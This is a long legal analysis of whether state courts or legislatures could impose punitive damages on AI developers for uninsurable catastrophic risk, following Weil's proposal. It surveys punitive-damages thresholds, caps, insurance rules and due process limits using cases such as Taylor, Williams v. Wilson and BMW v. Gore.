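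The biggest difference between raising the threshold and lowering it is reliance on the old rule. When courts in Maine and Maryland raised the threshold, plaintiffs lost out, and the judges saw no unfairness in that. People don't plan to be injured, so they don't make decisions based on the punitive damages they might collect. But a developer decides what to test, when to release a system and how much insurance to buy partly based on what it might owe. Its claim would be weaker if it had relied on the old rule only to avoid paying for a danger it knew about, but a court could not dismiss its reliance as easily as Maryland's court dismissed the plaintiffs'.

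A willing court could write a respectable opinion on two of these grounds, purpose and changed conditions. The others would let a cautious court refuse, and Weil expects caution. He thinks courts are more even-handed than legislatures, which almost always limit liability when they reform tort law, and he notes that judges have created several doctrines that help plaintiffs. But he considers this change too large for most judges. He points out that judges did not follow Polinsky and Shavell either, though both are more prestigious than he is.

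The plaintiff would also need the court to base the award on injuries that never happened. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* counts this as a second big request. If a court dropped the recklessness requirement but told jurors to base the amount on how badly the defendant had behaved, a careful developer might owe $1 in punitive damages.

### Could a court limit the change to AI?

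Weil says a court could not waive the recklessness requirement for AI and keep it for everything else. He thinks courts could impose strict liability for compensatory damages, however, because judges can add AI development to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. He calls this a modest request but doubts that courts will soon grant it for any kind of software.

Maryland's history supports him only in part. Its court wrote a punitive damages rule for a single activity, driving, so courts evidently have that power. But people with other kinds of injury then asked for the same treatment, and lower courts agreed. It is hard to explain to someone hurt by a reckless manufacturer why only reckless drivers should owe punitive damages.

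Something similar happened in *Zenobia*. The court gave product cases their own definition of malice because a manufacturer rarely intends to hurt a particular customer. Judge McAuliffe agreed with that definition but argued in a separate opinion that the same state of mind should be enough in other accident cases. A special rule is likely to spread when the reason for it applies equally well elsewhere.

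By that standard, a rule for AI alone would not last, because AI is not the only source of uninsurable risks. A commenter on his post mentioned laboratory accidents that could kill tens of millions of people. A court that imposed punitive damages on an AI developer for risking a pandemic, but not on a laboratory that created the same risk, would have to explain the difference.

A rule for all abnormally dangerous activities would be both too broad and too narrow, although it looks more principled and the category already exists. It would cover a blasting contractor, whom strict liability for compensatory damages is enough to deter because the worst accident he is likely to cause would kill a few people. Awarding punitive damages against him after careful work would serve no purpose unless his victims often failed to sue. The rule would also miss a common activity that carried an uninsurable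 risk, because only uncommon activities qualify as abnormally dangerous. AI development might itself stop qualifying if it became common enough.

*Wangen* and *Zenobia* also count against using the type of claim as the test. The judges insisted that punitive damages depend on what the defendant did, not on the legal label of the suit. That helped plaintiffs who sued under strict liability and could prove aggravated conduct, but it would hurt a strict liability plaintiff who could not prove such conduct.

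A better rule would require both an abnormally dangerous activity and an uninsurable risk. It would cover an advanced AI system and perhaps the virus laboratory, but not the blaster. The court would be charging the defendant for choosing to run a risk that it could never pay for. Judges would have to decide where uninsurability begins. Weil told Filan that current liability policies cover at most around $10 billion, although his article used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start at the low end of that range and let a company raise the threshold by showing that it could buy more cover.

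Weil is therefore right that a court could not write a principled rule for AI alone, but it could write one that left almost all of tort law unchanged. It could also proceed in stages, holding in an early case only that training an advanced AI system is abnormally dangerous and leaving punitive damages for later. Maryland's court did something similar in 1992, when it put off several other questions about punitive damages.

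### Delay and past conduct

A legislature can tell developers what they will owe before anyone is hurt. Weil says courts cannot credibly announce a rule in advance, because they can only decide the cases that come to them. That is true of binding rules, but judges can warn that a rule may change. Maine's court said it was willing to reconsider punitive damages years before it did so. In Maryland, a 1969 opinion called for a clearer rule about road accidents three years before the court adopted one, and three judges argued for a higher threshold a year before *Zenobia*. A developer's lawyers would notice such a warning, though it would not tell them how much to set aside.

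Court cases are also slow. Tuttle's accident happened in July 1977, and Maine's court ruled in June 1985. The Wisconsin plaintiffs waited nearly five years after their crash for a decision that only allowed them to go on to trial. The Virginia question was answered faster, in about two years, but the answer did not settle what anyone owed. Weil warns that if AI abilities grow very quickly, the first liability cases may not get through the courts in time to make companies more careful.

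A decision on the threshold usually applies to past conduct. Violette applied Maine's new threshold to all pending cases. Maryland's court distinguished between correcting its own mistakes and changing the common law. A change in the common law ordinarily applies to the parties in the case and to claims that arise later, but the court treated the 1972 decision as a mistake, so the correction also applied to earlier accidents. The drunk driver in Rodowsky's case benefited from a 1992 decision even though he had crashed in 1989, when a jury could still have punished recklessness.

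Suppose Maryland's court dropped the recklessness requirement in 2032 and treated this as a change in the common law. The developer in that case would owe punitive damages for a system it released years earlier under the old rule. So would another developer whose system was released in 2027 but first injured someone in 2033. Neither could go back and take more care, and both would argue they had no fair notice.

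The court could avoid this by applying the new rule only to future conduct. But then the plaintiff who had paid for years of litigation would get no punitive damages, so few people would bring such a case. Maine's court applied its new rule in Raymond's case partly because the party who wins a change in the law should benefit from it.

The possibility of a retroactive decision may lead developers to take more care even before any court makes one. In the earlier illustration, the developer ran an uninsurable risk worth $1 billion. If its lawyers thought there was a 5 percent chance that a court would adopt Weil's formula in time for its own case, its expected punitive damages would be $50 million. That would justify some extra spending on testing, although the developer might spend the money on lawyers instead.

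### When the case is in federal court

A suit between citizens of different states can often go to federal court, and many suits against AI developers would qualify. The federal judge must apply state law as it stands. Judge Friendly, a federal appeals judge, listed many objections to punitive damages in a 1967 product case but concluded that New York law allowed them. Soon after *Zenobia*, federal judge Smalkin had to decide whether a punitive claim over a car collision could proceed, and he treated the question as one of interpreting the Maryland court's opinion. A federal judge who agreed with Weil would also have to apply existing state law.

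The federal judge could send the question to the state's highest court, as the judge in Virginia did. But the Maryland statute he used covers only questions on which there appears to be no controlling precedent. In a state whose highest court has plainly required malice or recklessness, a developer would argue that this precedent controls. The plaintiff would reply that no court has yet decided how to treat an uninsurable risk. If the judge sided with the developer, the plaintiff could lose without any state judge hearing her argument.

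### What one state could achieve

Weil wants plaintiffs to try anyway, because he thinks a change in even one state would be valuable. State courts draw on each other's opinions. According to *Zenobia*, courts in Arizona and Hawaii looked to Maine's opinion when they raised the standard of proof for punitive damages, and Maryland's court relied on the same opinion for both the standard of proof and the threshold. If one court lowered the threshold, others could adopt its reasoning and observe the results.

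The direct effect on developers would be smaller. Under Weil's formula, each plaintiff collects only her share of the charge for the uninsurable risk. If a state accounted for 2 percent of the compensable harm a system was likely to cause, and no other state followed it, the developer would expect to pay $20 million for the $1 billion risk. A larger state's ruling would have more effect. The court could instead divide the full charge among cases in its own state, but then that state's plaintiffs would collect for the risk to the entire country, and the developer would challenge the award under the Constitution.

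A plaintiff who lost might still help change the law. Weil thinks raising the argument in court would put the issue on the political agenda. Judges who found it persuasive but too bold could say, as Ryan did, that the legislature should decide. Lawmakers sometimes respond to decisions about this threshold. Six years after Tuttle lost her punitive damages, a state senator introduced *An Act to Clarify Implied or Legal Malice* (1991) in the Maine Legislature, a bill to codify a rule on punitive damages.

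## What could a state legislature do that a court could not?

A legislature can act before any accident or lawsuit. It can lower the culpability threshold for only the activities it chooses, lift caps on damages, require developers to carry insurance, and send part of an award to a public fund. In at least half the states, only the legislature can lower the threshold, because statutes there set the terms on which courts may award punitive damages. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil considers his proposal more likely to be adopted by a legislature than by a court.

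### How a statute replaces common law

A state legislature can change tort rules that courts have made, as the Congressional Research Service (2011) explains in a report on medical malpractice. If a valid state statute conflicts with the state's common law, judges must follow the statute. Lawyers call this displacement. Some writers call it preemption, but that word usually means federal law overriding state law.

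Once a statute displaces the common law, judges must interpret the statute and can no longer choose the rule they think best. In *Wangen*, Wisconsin's judges decided for themselves that reckless disregard was enough for punitive damages. The state now has a statute on the subject, which *House Workgroup on Punitive Damages Final Report* (Morton, Nestor and Smith, 2017) classifies as requiring conscious disregard, meaning that the defendant knew his actions would probably injure someone. If Wisconsin's highest court came to agree with Weil, it could adopt his rule only if the statute's wording supported it.

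Judges sometimes rule that a statute has replaced tort claims even though the legislature never said so. Suppose a state requires developers to test their systems for dangerous abilities. A developer that ran the tests and still caused an accident might argue that the new law had replaced tort claims over the same danger. Weil told Filan that losing tort liability this way would be a really bad outcome. He thinks a legislature can easily prevent it with a savings clause, a sentence stating that the act leaves tort liability in place.

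### Where each state's threshold comes from

In a report for Maryland legislators, Morton and colleagues used a national survey by the law firm Wilson Elser to count 43 states where punitive damages are generally available, four where a statute must expressly authorise them, and three that prohibit them. They cite a statute as the source of the threshold for 22 of the 43 states, only court decisions for 20, and neither for North Dakota. These citations are a rough guide, since a court decision may interpret a statute and legislatures may have changed the law since 2017.

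| Source of the threshold | Examples | Who could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Court decisions | Arizona, Hawaii, Maine, Maryland, New York, Pennsylvania | The highest court or the legislature |
| A general statute on punitive damages | California, Florida, Georgia, New Jersey, Texas | The legislature |
| Separate statutes for particular wrongs | Louisiana, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, South Dakota | The legislature, by adding another statute |
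| No punitive damages | Michigan, Nebraska, Washington | The legislature, unless the state constitution forbids it |

Where courts set the threshold for punitive damages, a legislature can keep the general rule and pass an exception for catastrophic risk. Maryland courts require actual malice in most accident cases, but more than 40 Maryland statutes, nearly half of them protecting consumers, authorise punitive damages for particular wrongs. Most of these statutes concern intentional misconduct, and they usually limit the award to a multiple of the plaintiff's loss. They are therefore a precedent for passing narrow rules, but not for imposing punitive damages on a company that was careful.

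If a state already has a general punitive damages statute, the legislature must specify how a new act relates to it. If a Georgia bill made developers liable for "punitive damages" after a near miss without addressing the existing statute, a judge would probably apply the state's existing definition, and the plaintiff would still have to prove conscious disregard.

Massachusetts and the other states that allow punitive damages only under a specific statute may be the simplest places to legislate, because their lawmakers already decide which wrongs warrant them. Legislating is harder in states that prohibit punitive damages. A legislature can repeal a statutory prohibition and displace one that comes from case law, but it cannot override the state constitution. It might instead create a separate charge for uninsurable risk, under the kind of name Markel suggested, and hope that judges accept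 that the charge is not punitive damages.

### California's court and legislature

California's courts and legislature have taken turns changing the threshold for punitive damages. Section 3294 of the state's Civil Code long allowed them for "oppression, fraud, or malice" without defining malice. In 1958, a state appeals court held that a drunk driver had behaved recklessly and illegally but not maliciously.

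The state's supreme court reconsidered the point in *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979). Cameron Taylor alleged that Clair Stille, the driver who hit him, was an alcoholic who had already caused one serious accident while drunk and had several drunk driving convictions. Stille had nevertheless taken a job that involved delivering alcohol by car, and according to Taylor, Stille was drinking at the wheel when they collided. The trial judge dismissed the claim for $100,000 in punitive damages because Taylor had not alleged that Stille meant to hurt anyone.

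Justice Richardson, writing for four of the seven justices, restored the claim. He held that malice included conscious disregard of other people's safety. The plaintiff had to show that the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct and "wilfully and deliberately failed to avoid" them. Richardson did not think Stille's record was essential. Anyone who drank to the point of intoxication, knowing he would have to drive afterwards, could owe punitive damages. But he added that even reckless disobedience of traffic laws would not ordinarily be enough.

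Chief Justice Bird agreed that this case should go to a jury because Stille knew from experience what might happen. She objected to the broader rule, which would reach someone who drank too much wine at dinner and then drove home, and she warned of a "Pandora's Box of punitive damages".

The judges were able to change the threshold without changing the statute because the legislature had left "malice" undefined. The legislature could change the law back, and Richardson knew how quickly it might act. The year before, his court had held people who serve alcohol responsible for what drunk drivers do, and the legislature had promptly made the servers immune.

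In 1980 California's legislature amended Civil Code section 3294 so that a company owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if an officer, director or managing agent shared in the wrong. The amendment also added definitions, which the section had lacked when Richardson wrote his opinion, and the definition of malice kept his idea of conscious disregard. The legislature narrowed that definition in 1987. Malice now requires either an intent to injure or "despicable conduct" that the defendant carries on with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety.

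In *College Hospital Inc. v. Superior Court* (1994), the court had to decide what the new words meant. A hospital manager had an affair with a psychiatric patient, took about $8,000 in cash and gifts from her and then left her. She later needed hospital treatment. The hospital's chief administrator had heard a rumour about the two of them and confronted the manager, but did nothing more after the manager denied it. The patient argued that accepting this denial was malicious.

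The justices disagreed. They thought "willful" probably added little to *Taylor*, but they treated "despicable" as a new limit on punitive damages because they assumed the legislature had added the word for a reason. They gave it its ordinary dictionary meaning of base, vile or contemptible, and no evidence suggested that the administrator had behaved that way. The court did not ask whether adding "despicable" was wise, though it could have if the threshold had been common law.

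California judges still use the earlier case, *Taylor*. In 2025, the Santa Barbara Superior Court called it the seminal decision in this area, while quoting the legislature's definition as the governing rule. If a developer took every known precaution, a plaintiff could hardly call its conduct base or vile, and no California court could award her punitive damages unless the legislature rewrote section 3294 or created an exception to it.

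### A statute that failed in Kentucky

A statute can displace a common law rule only if it is valid, and a state constitution may prevent the legislature from changing the rule. In 1988, Kentucky's legislature tried to raise the state's threshold for punitive damages. Courts there had long allowed them for gross negligence, which a jury could find without deciding what the defendant was thinking. The new statute defined malice as either a specific intent to injure or flagrant indifference together with a "subjective awareness" that death or bodily harm would result.

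Two years later, a drunk driver, Teri Williams, hit Patricia Wilson, a teacher on her way to work in Lexington. Williams pleaded guilty to drunk driving but did not testify in Wilson's civil suit. The trial judge decided that without Williams's testimony, no evidence showed she had known she would hurt someone. He then held the statute unconstitutional and let the jury consider punitive damages under the old rule.

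In *Williams v. Wilson* (1998), the Supreme Court of Kentucky agreed with him, six to one. Justice Lambert relied on the doctrine of jural rights, under which the legislature may not abolish rights to sue that were well established when Kentucky adopted its constitution in 1891. The constitution promises a remedy for every injury and forbids the legislature to limit the amount an injured person may recover. Lambert found that punitive damages for gross negligence were well established by 1891. He also worried that defendants would stay away from trial, since their absence could make awareness impossible to prove.

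Justice Cooper dissented. He thought the legislature had only set a standard for punitive damages, not abolished them. A jury could infer from Williams's drunk driving that she knew the danger, just as juries infer a criminal's state of mind from his actions. Cooper also considered the doctrine an invention. Kentucky's court had borrowed it in 1932 from an Oregon case, and Oregon's courts had since abandoned it. Chief Justice Stephens shared some of these doubts but voted with the majority out of respect for precedent.

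Cooper's argument about inference is persuasive, and a court that accepted it could have kept the statute and still let Wilson recover. But the Kentucky Court of Appeals followed the decision in 2010, using jural rights to strike down a statutory bar on punitive damages against businesses that serve alcohol to drunk drivers. The 1988 section still appears in the Kentucky General Assembly's *Kentucky Revised Statutes*, and the survey by Morton and colleagues quotes its definition of malice as though it were in force, so a lawyer who relied on either source alone would get Kentucky's threshold wrong.

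The doctrine protects a plaintiff's right to recover, so it would not stop Kentucky from lowering the threshold, but it could lead a court to strike down a damages cap included as a compromise. Suppose a bill dropped the recklessness requirement for AI developers but capped their punitive damages at $1 billion. A plaintiff who could prove gross negligence would argue that she already had a right to uncapped damages and that the bill took it away. If a court struck down the cap and kept the rest, developers would face broader liability without the limit they had accepted in return. The drafters can prevent this by stating that the whole act fails if a court removes the cap.

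### Whom the bill covers

A legislature has more freedom than a court to deal with one danger at a time. A court that made an exception for AI would have to explain why the exception did not also cover a laboratory that risked a pandemic. A legislature still has to describe the danger precisely enough for companies to know whether the law covers them.

The bill could cover any system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer can check this before training starts, but the threshold would miss a small system that was unusually dangerous. As computers improve, it would also cover systems that are no longer at the frontier. Tests of what a system can do would match the danger better, although the developer could dispute the results and would not know them before training. The bill could instead cover every activity that creates an uninsurable risk. That would include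 the laboratory, but companies might not learn whether their work qualified until a judge ruled on it.

The bill must also deal with systems that several companies have built. In his interview with Weil, Filan imagined that one company makes a large general model, a second trains it further for a particular task, and a third deploys it. Weil thought the victim might be able to sue all three. In most states, he said, she could collect the whole judgment from any company found liable, which could then seek contributions from the others. Other states make each company pay only its own share.

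Making any of the companies pay in full makes sense for compensation, because the victim can still recover the full amount if one of them is bankrupt. It is harder to defend for punitive damages based on the risk each company took. If the clinical trial system had been built this way, the firm that ran the trial could owe $10 billion for a defect in a model it had bought. A bill could make each company liable for the full compensation but limit its punitive damages to the risk created by its own decisions.

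### What the plaintiff must prove

A gross negligence standard, however the bill defined it, would not make a careful developer liable for punitive damages. To make one liable, the bill would have to state that a plaintiff entitled to compensation may also recover punitive damages for the uninsurable risk without proving any further fault.

That sentence would achieve little unless the plaintiff was already entitled to compensation. If state law required her to prove negligence, a careful developer would owe her nothing. Weil therefore wants legislatures to instruct courts to apply strict liability to a specified set of AI harms, so judges would not have to decide whether AI development is abnormally dangerous.

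In California, the drafters would also have to address the subdivision on employers, which requires an officer, director or managing agent to have taken part in the wrong. If they removed the malice requirement for AI developers but left that subdivision in place, a large developer's lawyers would argue that nothing had changed, because every large developer is a corporation.

Standards of proof are another obstacle. Morton and colleagues found that 35 states required clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, and eight required only a preponderance. Colorado required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. No plaintiff could prove a one in 10,000 chance of disaster to that standard when experts disagree about the estimate. A bill could keep the higher standard for what the developer did and require only a preponderance for the size of the risk, since estimating the risk doesn't accuse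 the developer of wrongdoing.

### When the law takes effect

Like the courts in Maine and Maryland, California's highest court applied its new threshold to people who had already acted. Donald Peterson was hurt in April 1979, four months before *Taylor*, when the car he was riding in crashed. The driver had been drinking. In *Peterson v. Superior Court* (1982), the court held that Peterson could seek punitive damages under the new rule. Justice Broussard thought that earlier cases had made the change foreseeable. He also feared that, because cases were slow to reach trial, applying the rule only to later accidents could delay its deterrent effect until as late as 1985. Richardson, who had written *Taylor*, dissented.

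A legislature can give developers notice by setting a date, but it must decide which event has to occur after that date for the act to apply. If the act covered only systems trained after the date, developers could calculate the cost before they began training, but every existing system would be exempt, even if companies kept selling it for years. If the act covered any injury after the date, a developer might owe billions for a system it had already released and could not withdraw. A reasonable compromise would cover systems that the developer still offered six months after the act passed, which would give developers time to withdraw a dangerous system or insure it.

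### Caps and the size of the award

Lowering the threshold would do little in a state that caps punitive damages. Morton and colleagues counted 27 states with statutory limits. The count includes Arkansas, although the constitutions of Arkansas and Arizona forbid caps, according to Faegre Drinker's *Damages Caps in Product Liability Cases* (2024). California has no cap on punitive damages.

In the clinical trial illustration, the patients' injuries cost $50 million, and Weil's formula produced a punitive award of $10 billion. The table applies some of the caps that Morton and colleagues list, treating the patients as a single plaintiff. The last column shows the developer's expected payment before release, when the near miss had a 1 in 10 chance and the uninsurable risk was valued at $1 billion.

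| State | Cap on punitive damages | Largest punitive award | Expected cost before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $250,000, except in product liability cases | $250,000 | $25,000 |
| Montana | $10 million, or 3 percent of net worth if that is less | $10 million | $1 million |
| Colorado | Equal to compensatory damages, or up to three times as much in some cases | $50 million to $150 million | $5 million to $15 million |
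| New Jersey | $350,000 or five times compensatory damages | $250 million | $25 million |
| No cap | None | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Even under New Jersey's relatively generous cap, the developer would pay only 2.5 percent of the cost of the risk. In Georgia, the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether the trial system counted as a product. A court can strike down a cap that violates the constitution, as Alabama's highest court has done, but it cannot remove a cap merely because the cap weakens deterrence.

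Under a judge-made rule in Connecticut, common law punitive damages can cover only the plaintiff's litigation expenses (Pandya, 2025, *Punitive Damages in Connecticut*). If Connecticut dropped its recklessness requirement and changed nothing else, the patients could recover their legal costs but nothing for the risk of a catastrophe.

A legislature that removed the cap would still have to tell juries how to calculate the award, including the neglected question of what value to put on a life. The illustration used $10 million, roughly the figure regulators use. Weil told Filan that tort judgments tend to be lower, largely because they leave out what a person's life was worth to that person. If juries used $5 million, the expected uninsurable harm would fall to $500 million and the punitive award to $5 billion. The bill could name a figure or adopt the one federal agencies use.

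### Insurance

A legislature can require an entire industry to carry insurance, which a court cannot do. Weil proposes requiring coverage both for training a system and for releasing it. The amount required before training would depend on how dangerous the developer and its insurer expected the system to be, and the amount required before release would depend on tests of what the system could do. If no insurer would sell the policy, the requirement would work as a ban, so lawmakers should decide beforehand whether they want that result.

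They must also decide whether the policy may pay punitive damages. The insurance broker WTW's *Punitive Damages* (2021) counts at least 26 states that allow it, while Wilson Elser's *Punitive Damages Review* (2018) lists California, Florida, Illinois and Massachusetts among those that generally do not. In *Peterson*, California's court reasoned that a drunk driver who can pass the penalty on to his insurer has less to fear from it. A separate statute forbids insurance for wilful acts, but the court still let insurers pay compensation for an accident that a drunk driver caused through conscious disregard, because he had not meant to hurt anyone.

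The case for allowing insurance to cover punitive damages is stronger when the damages are for uninsurable risk, because an insurer has no reason to guard against an award it will never pay. If California required developers to buy insurance and kept its present rule against covering punitive damages, the policy would exclude the largest award. However, a developer with full cover might take more risks unless the insurer inspected its work and adjusted the premium. A statute could allow cover but make the developer pay the first part of any award.

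### Sending part of the award to a public fund

Some states already take a share of punitive damages. *Punitive Damages*, by the insurance company Markel, lists Alaska, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Missouri, Oregon and Utah. Most take between 50 and 75 percent. Some put the money in the treasury, and others reserve it for particular funds.

This arrangement suits Weil's proposal better than it suits most punitive awards, because the money reflects a danger to the public. If the state took 75 percent of the $10 billion award, the patients would keep $2.5 billion on top of their compensation, far more than they would need to make suing worthwhile. Keeping even 1 percent of the award would give them $100 million.

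But a large public share gives the parties a reason to settle after the verdict. Suppose the developer owes $10 billion, of which the patients will receive only $2.5 billion. If the developer and the patients settle for $5 billion and describe it all as compensation, both gain and the fund gets nothing. The bill could require the state's consent to any settlement after a punitive verdict. It would be much harder to stop the parties from settling before trial, when nobody knows what the jury would award.

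New York's experience suggests that states should not count on revenue from sharing laws. According to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Checks and Balances on Punitive Damages*, the state passed a sharing law in 1992, expecting sizable revenue. In the first ten months it received four orders or judgments that included punitive damages and collected $15,000. The legislature later repealed the law. A fund for AI safety research that depended on near misses for revenue would be just as unreliable, and it would have the most money when developers' safety performance was worst.

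Plaintiffs may also object that the state is taking their property. Alaska's law survived such a challenge in *Reust* (2005), according to *Punitive Damages in Each State*. The objection should be weaker if the act sets the state's share before the plaintiff is injured, because she then never had a right to the whole award.

### Lobbying, overbreadth and departing companies

Legislatures have mostly cut back punitive damages. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (2023) describes the caps and other limits of recent decades as a response to awards that had grown dramatically since the 1970s. New York's four judgments in ten months fit that account poorly, though one state's figures prove little about the rest. Business groups have also worked to raise the threshold for awarding punitive damages. The American Tort Reform Association's *Punitive Damages* includes among its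 reforms a statute that replaced "willful indifference" with the stricter "deliberate disregard".

A bill to lower the threshold would therefore meet experienced opponents, who might defeat it or accept the lower threshold in exchange for capping punitive damages at five times compensatory damages. That cap would limit the clinical trial award to $250 million. In a state with no existing cap, the trade could leave the public with less protection than before, because the cap would also limit awards against reckless developers.

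Maryland's experience shows how difficult even a modest expansion can be. After several bills to make punitive damages easier to win, especially against drunk drivers, leaders of the House of Delegates set up a study group of legislators, plaintiffs' and defense lawyers, and people from the insurance and health care industries. One submission warned that the change would raise the cost of car insurance without deterring drunk driving. After three meetings in late 2016, the members unanimously agreed that they had not reached a consensus. Lawmakers could not agree on expanding punitive damages against drunk drivers, so they are unlikely to agree quickly on charging careful companies for disasters that never happened.

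The risk of covering too many systems is a better reason for caution than the politics. An act written for the few most powerful AI systems could come to cover thousands of ordinary ones, whose makers would have to insure against a catastrophe they could not cause. Courts could not fix this by rewriting the threshold, because the statute would have taken away their power to do so. Statutory wording can also last for decades, as California's "despicable" requirement has since 1987. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by making the act expire unless they voted to renew it, or by letting an expert agency exempt systems that had proved safe.

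Opponents would also say that developers will leave. Valdes, in *Evolving Standards and Limits on Punitive Damages*, reports the Chamber of Commerce's argument that a state without limits on punitive damages is not "business friendly". That argument is about a state's reputation and does not show that any company has moved because of the threshold for punitive damages. Moving also might not help a developer much. In *Smith v. Gray Concrete Pipe*, the family sued in Virginia, but Maryland's rule on punitive damages mattered because the crash had happened in Maryland. If the act covered injuries within the state, a developer that moved its offices from California to Nevada could still owe damages to patients in California.

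The argument is stronger against a bill that charges companies for training a system within the state, since they could train it elsewhere. A developer could also stop offering its system to the state's residents. If the system is as dangerous as Weil fears, residents would lose a useful product without becoming much safer, because a catastrophe that began in another state could still reach them.

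## Would the Constitution's due process limits allow it?

A state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, lift its cap on punitive damages and give juries a formula, and the courts could still throw out the award. The US Supreme Court has used the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process to limit punitive damages in every state. States have far more freedom to decide whether a defendant who was not reckless can owe punitive damages than to decide how large the award may be. Alabama, for example, has punished mere negligence since the nineteenth century. But the Court has overturned an award of 145 times compensatory damages, and Weil's formula produced one of 200 times in the clinical trial illustration.

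### Punishment without recklessness

The Court upheld Alabama's wrongful death statute in *Pizitz v. Yeldell* in 1927, but it did not overturn a punitive award as excessive until *BMW v. Gore* in 1996. Companies have argued ever since that *Gore* makes the Alabama statute unconstitutional.

After Denice Hayes died of acute liver failure, the makers of Tylenol argued that negligence cannot be reprehensible, so no jury could calculate a proper punishment for it. Her sister said Hayes had taken the painkiller as directed. The case was to be the first tried, with close to 200 similar claims before the same federal court. In *In re Tylenol*, Judge Stengel (2015) disagreed with the companies, holding that *Yeldell* was still good law. The Supreme Court had cited *Yeldell* with approval in 1991, and in early 1996, while *Gore* was pending, it declined to hear another challenge to the statute.

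That last point carries little weight, because a court that refuses to hear a case does not decide who was right. The companies had also attacked the statute as a whole, which is the hardest kind of challenge because they had to show that no award under it could ever be valid. A company that had been only slightly careless could still argue that its own award was too large.

The Alabama Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Tillis Trucking Co., Inc. v. Moses* (1999). Cynthia Moses died when she drove into the trailer of a logging truck that had pulled across a dark road. The court found nothing in *Gore* that required it to abandon more than a century of precedent, but it cut the award from $7 million to $1.5 million, about the most that the trucking company and its insurer could pay.

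Their reasoning is weak where it relies on an earlier case about a fireman killed by a fallen power line. The court in that case found the power company's conduct reprehensible enough because a state may make homicide expensive. That argument is circular because a judge applying *Gore* has to assess how blameworthy the conduct was, and the state's decision to punish it does not show that.

In *Boudreaux v. Pettaway* (2012), an anaesthesia practice in Mobile argued that it had no notice that it could owe punitive damages for its staff's mistakes. Justice Shaw cited *Yeldell* in rejecting that argument, and the court upheld a $4 million award. The court also declined to overrule the logging truck decision, although Justice Lyons had said in 2007 that he was dissatisfied with how it applied *Gore* to cases involving deaths. But state courts do not have the final say on what the federal Constitution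 means, and the US Supreme Court has not reviewed the statute again.

A developer's lawyers would probably rely on *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), where the Court said that judges should presume that compensatory damages have made the plaintiff whole. Punitive damages are then proper only if the defendant's conduct was "so reprehensible as to warrant the imposition of further sanctions". That presumption applies poorly to an Alabama death case, because the family gets no compensatory damages, but it applies well to Weil's proposal, under which plaintiffs would collect full compensation first. *Yeldell* could therefore remain good law in Alabama but give Weil's proposal little support in other states.

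*Yeldell* also concerned negligence. As Stengel explains, an Alabama jury considers whether the defendant could have prevented the death and how difficult that would have been, so it can match the award to the degree of carelessness. If a developer took every known precaution, the jury has no carelessness to measure. Weil's side could reply that Justice Stone described the statute as imposing liability "regardless of fault" on those who could prevent deaths. But the elevator operator was at fault, and Stone was defending a legislature's power, which a court could not claim when changing the common law.

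A state legislature can therefore probably allow punitive damages for negligence. Whether it can allow them against a careful company is an open question, and a state court's decision to do so without legislation would be harder to defend.

### How large an award may be

*Gore* began with a paint repair. BMW sold a car in Alabama without telling the buyer, Dr Gore, that it had repainted part of it. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensatory damages and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's high court reduced to $2 million. The US Supreme Court held that even $2 million was grossly excessive, because BMW had no fair notice that Alabama might punish it so severely. The opinion gave judges three guideposts for reviewing an award:

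- how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, which the Court considers the most important of the three
- the ratio between the punitive damages and the harm, or potential harm, to the plaintiff
- the civil penalties that the state imposes for comparable misconduct

All three guideposts favoured BMW. The loss was purely economic, and the company had shown no disregard for anyone's safety. The punitive damages were 500 times the compensatory damages, and the largest fine Alabama could impose for such conduct was $2,000.

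The Court tightened the second guidepost in *State Farm*, a case about an insurer's treatment of its policyholder. It held, by six votes to three, that $145 million in punitive damages was excessive where full compensation was $1 million. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, declined to set a fixed limit but said that single-digit multipliers were more likely to satisfy due process (opinion in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*). He added that when compensatory damages are substantial, an equal amount of punitive damages may be the most the Constitution allows.

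The table compares the main cases with the clinical trial illustration.

| Case | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Approximate ratio | Result in the US Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| *BMW v. Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Overturned |
| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Overturned |
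| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Overturned because of the jury's instructions |
| Clinical trial illustration | $50 million | $10 billion | 200 to 1 | None |

Courts can uphold a high ratio of punitive to compensatory damages when the compensatory award is small and the conduct especially bad, or when the injury is hard to detect or value. The law professor Michael Krauss, in *"Retributive Damages" and the Death of Private Ordering*, discusses a motel that knowingly rented out rooms infested with bed bugs. Its bitten guests won $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, about 37 times as much, and a federal appeals court upheld the award. Compensation alone would have been too small to make suing worthwhile or to stop the motel from renting out infested rooms again.

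The exception for injuries that are hard to detect resembles Polinsky and Shavell's argument that damages should rise when wrongdoers often escape liability. Weil could argue that uninsurable harm escapes liability more completely than the bed bug bites in the motel case. But the motel acted deliberately, and $50 million is not a small award. The last case in the Congressional Research Service (2010) account of these limits, *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*, also weighs against extending the exception. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Court cut $2.5 billion in punitive damages to about $507 million, the same as the compensatory damages. The Court was applying federal maritime law, so the one-to-one limit does not bind the states. But the decision shows how the justices viewed a very large punitive award when compensation was also large.

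### Counting a catastrophe that did not happen

The second guidepost includes potential harm, which seems to allow Weil's argument. The idea comes from *TXO v. Alliance*. TXO had cast doubt on another company's title to oil and gas rights, hoping to pay lower royalties. The other company spent only $19,000 defending its title, but the scheme could have cost it millions, and the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award. Justice Stevens's lead opinion, which represented the views of only three justices, borrowed an example from West Virginia's highest court. If a man fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, a jury could award the owner thousands of dollars in punitive damages.

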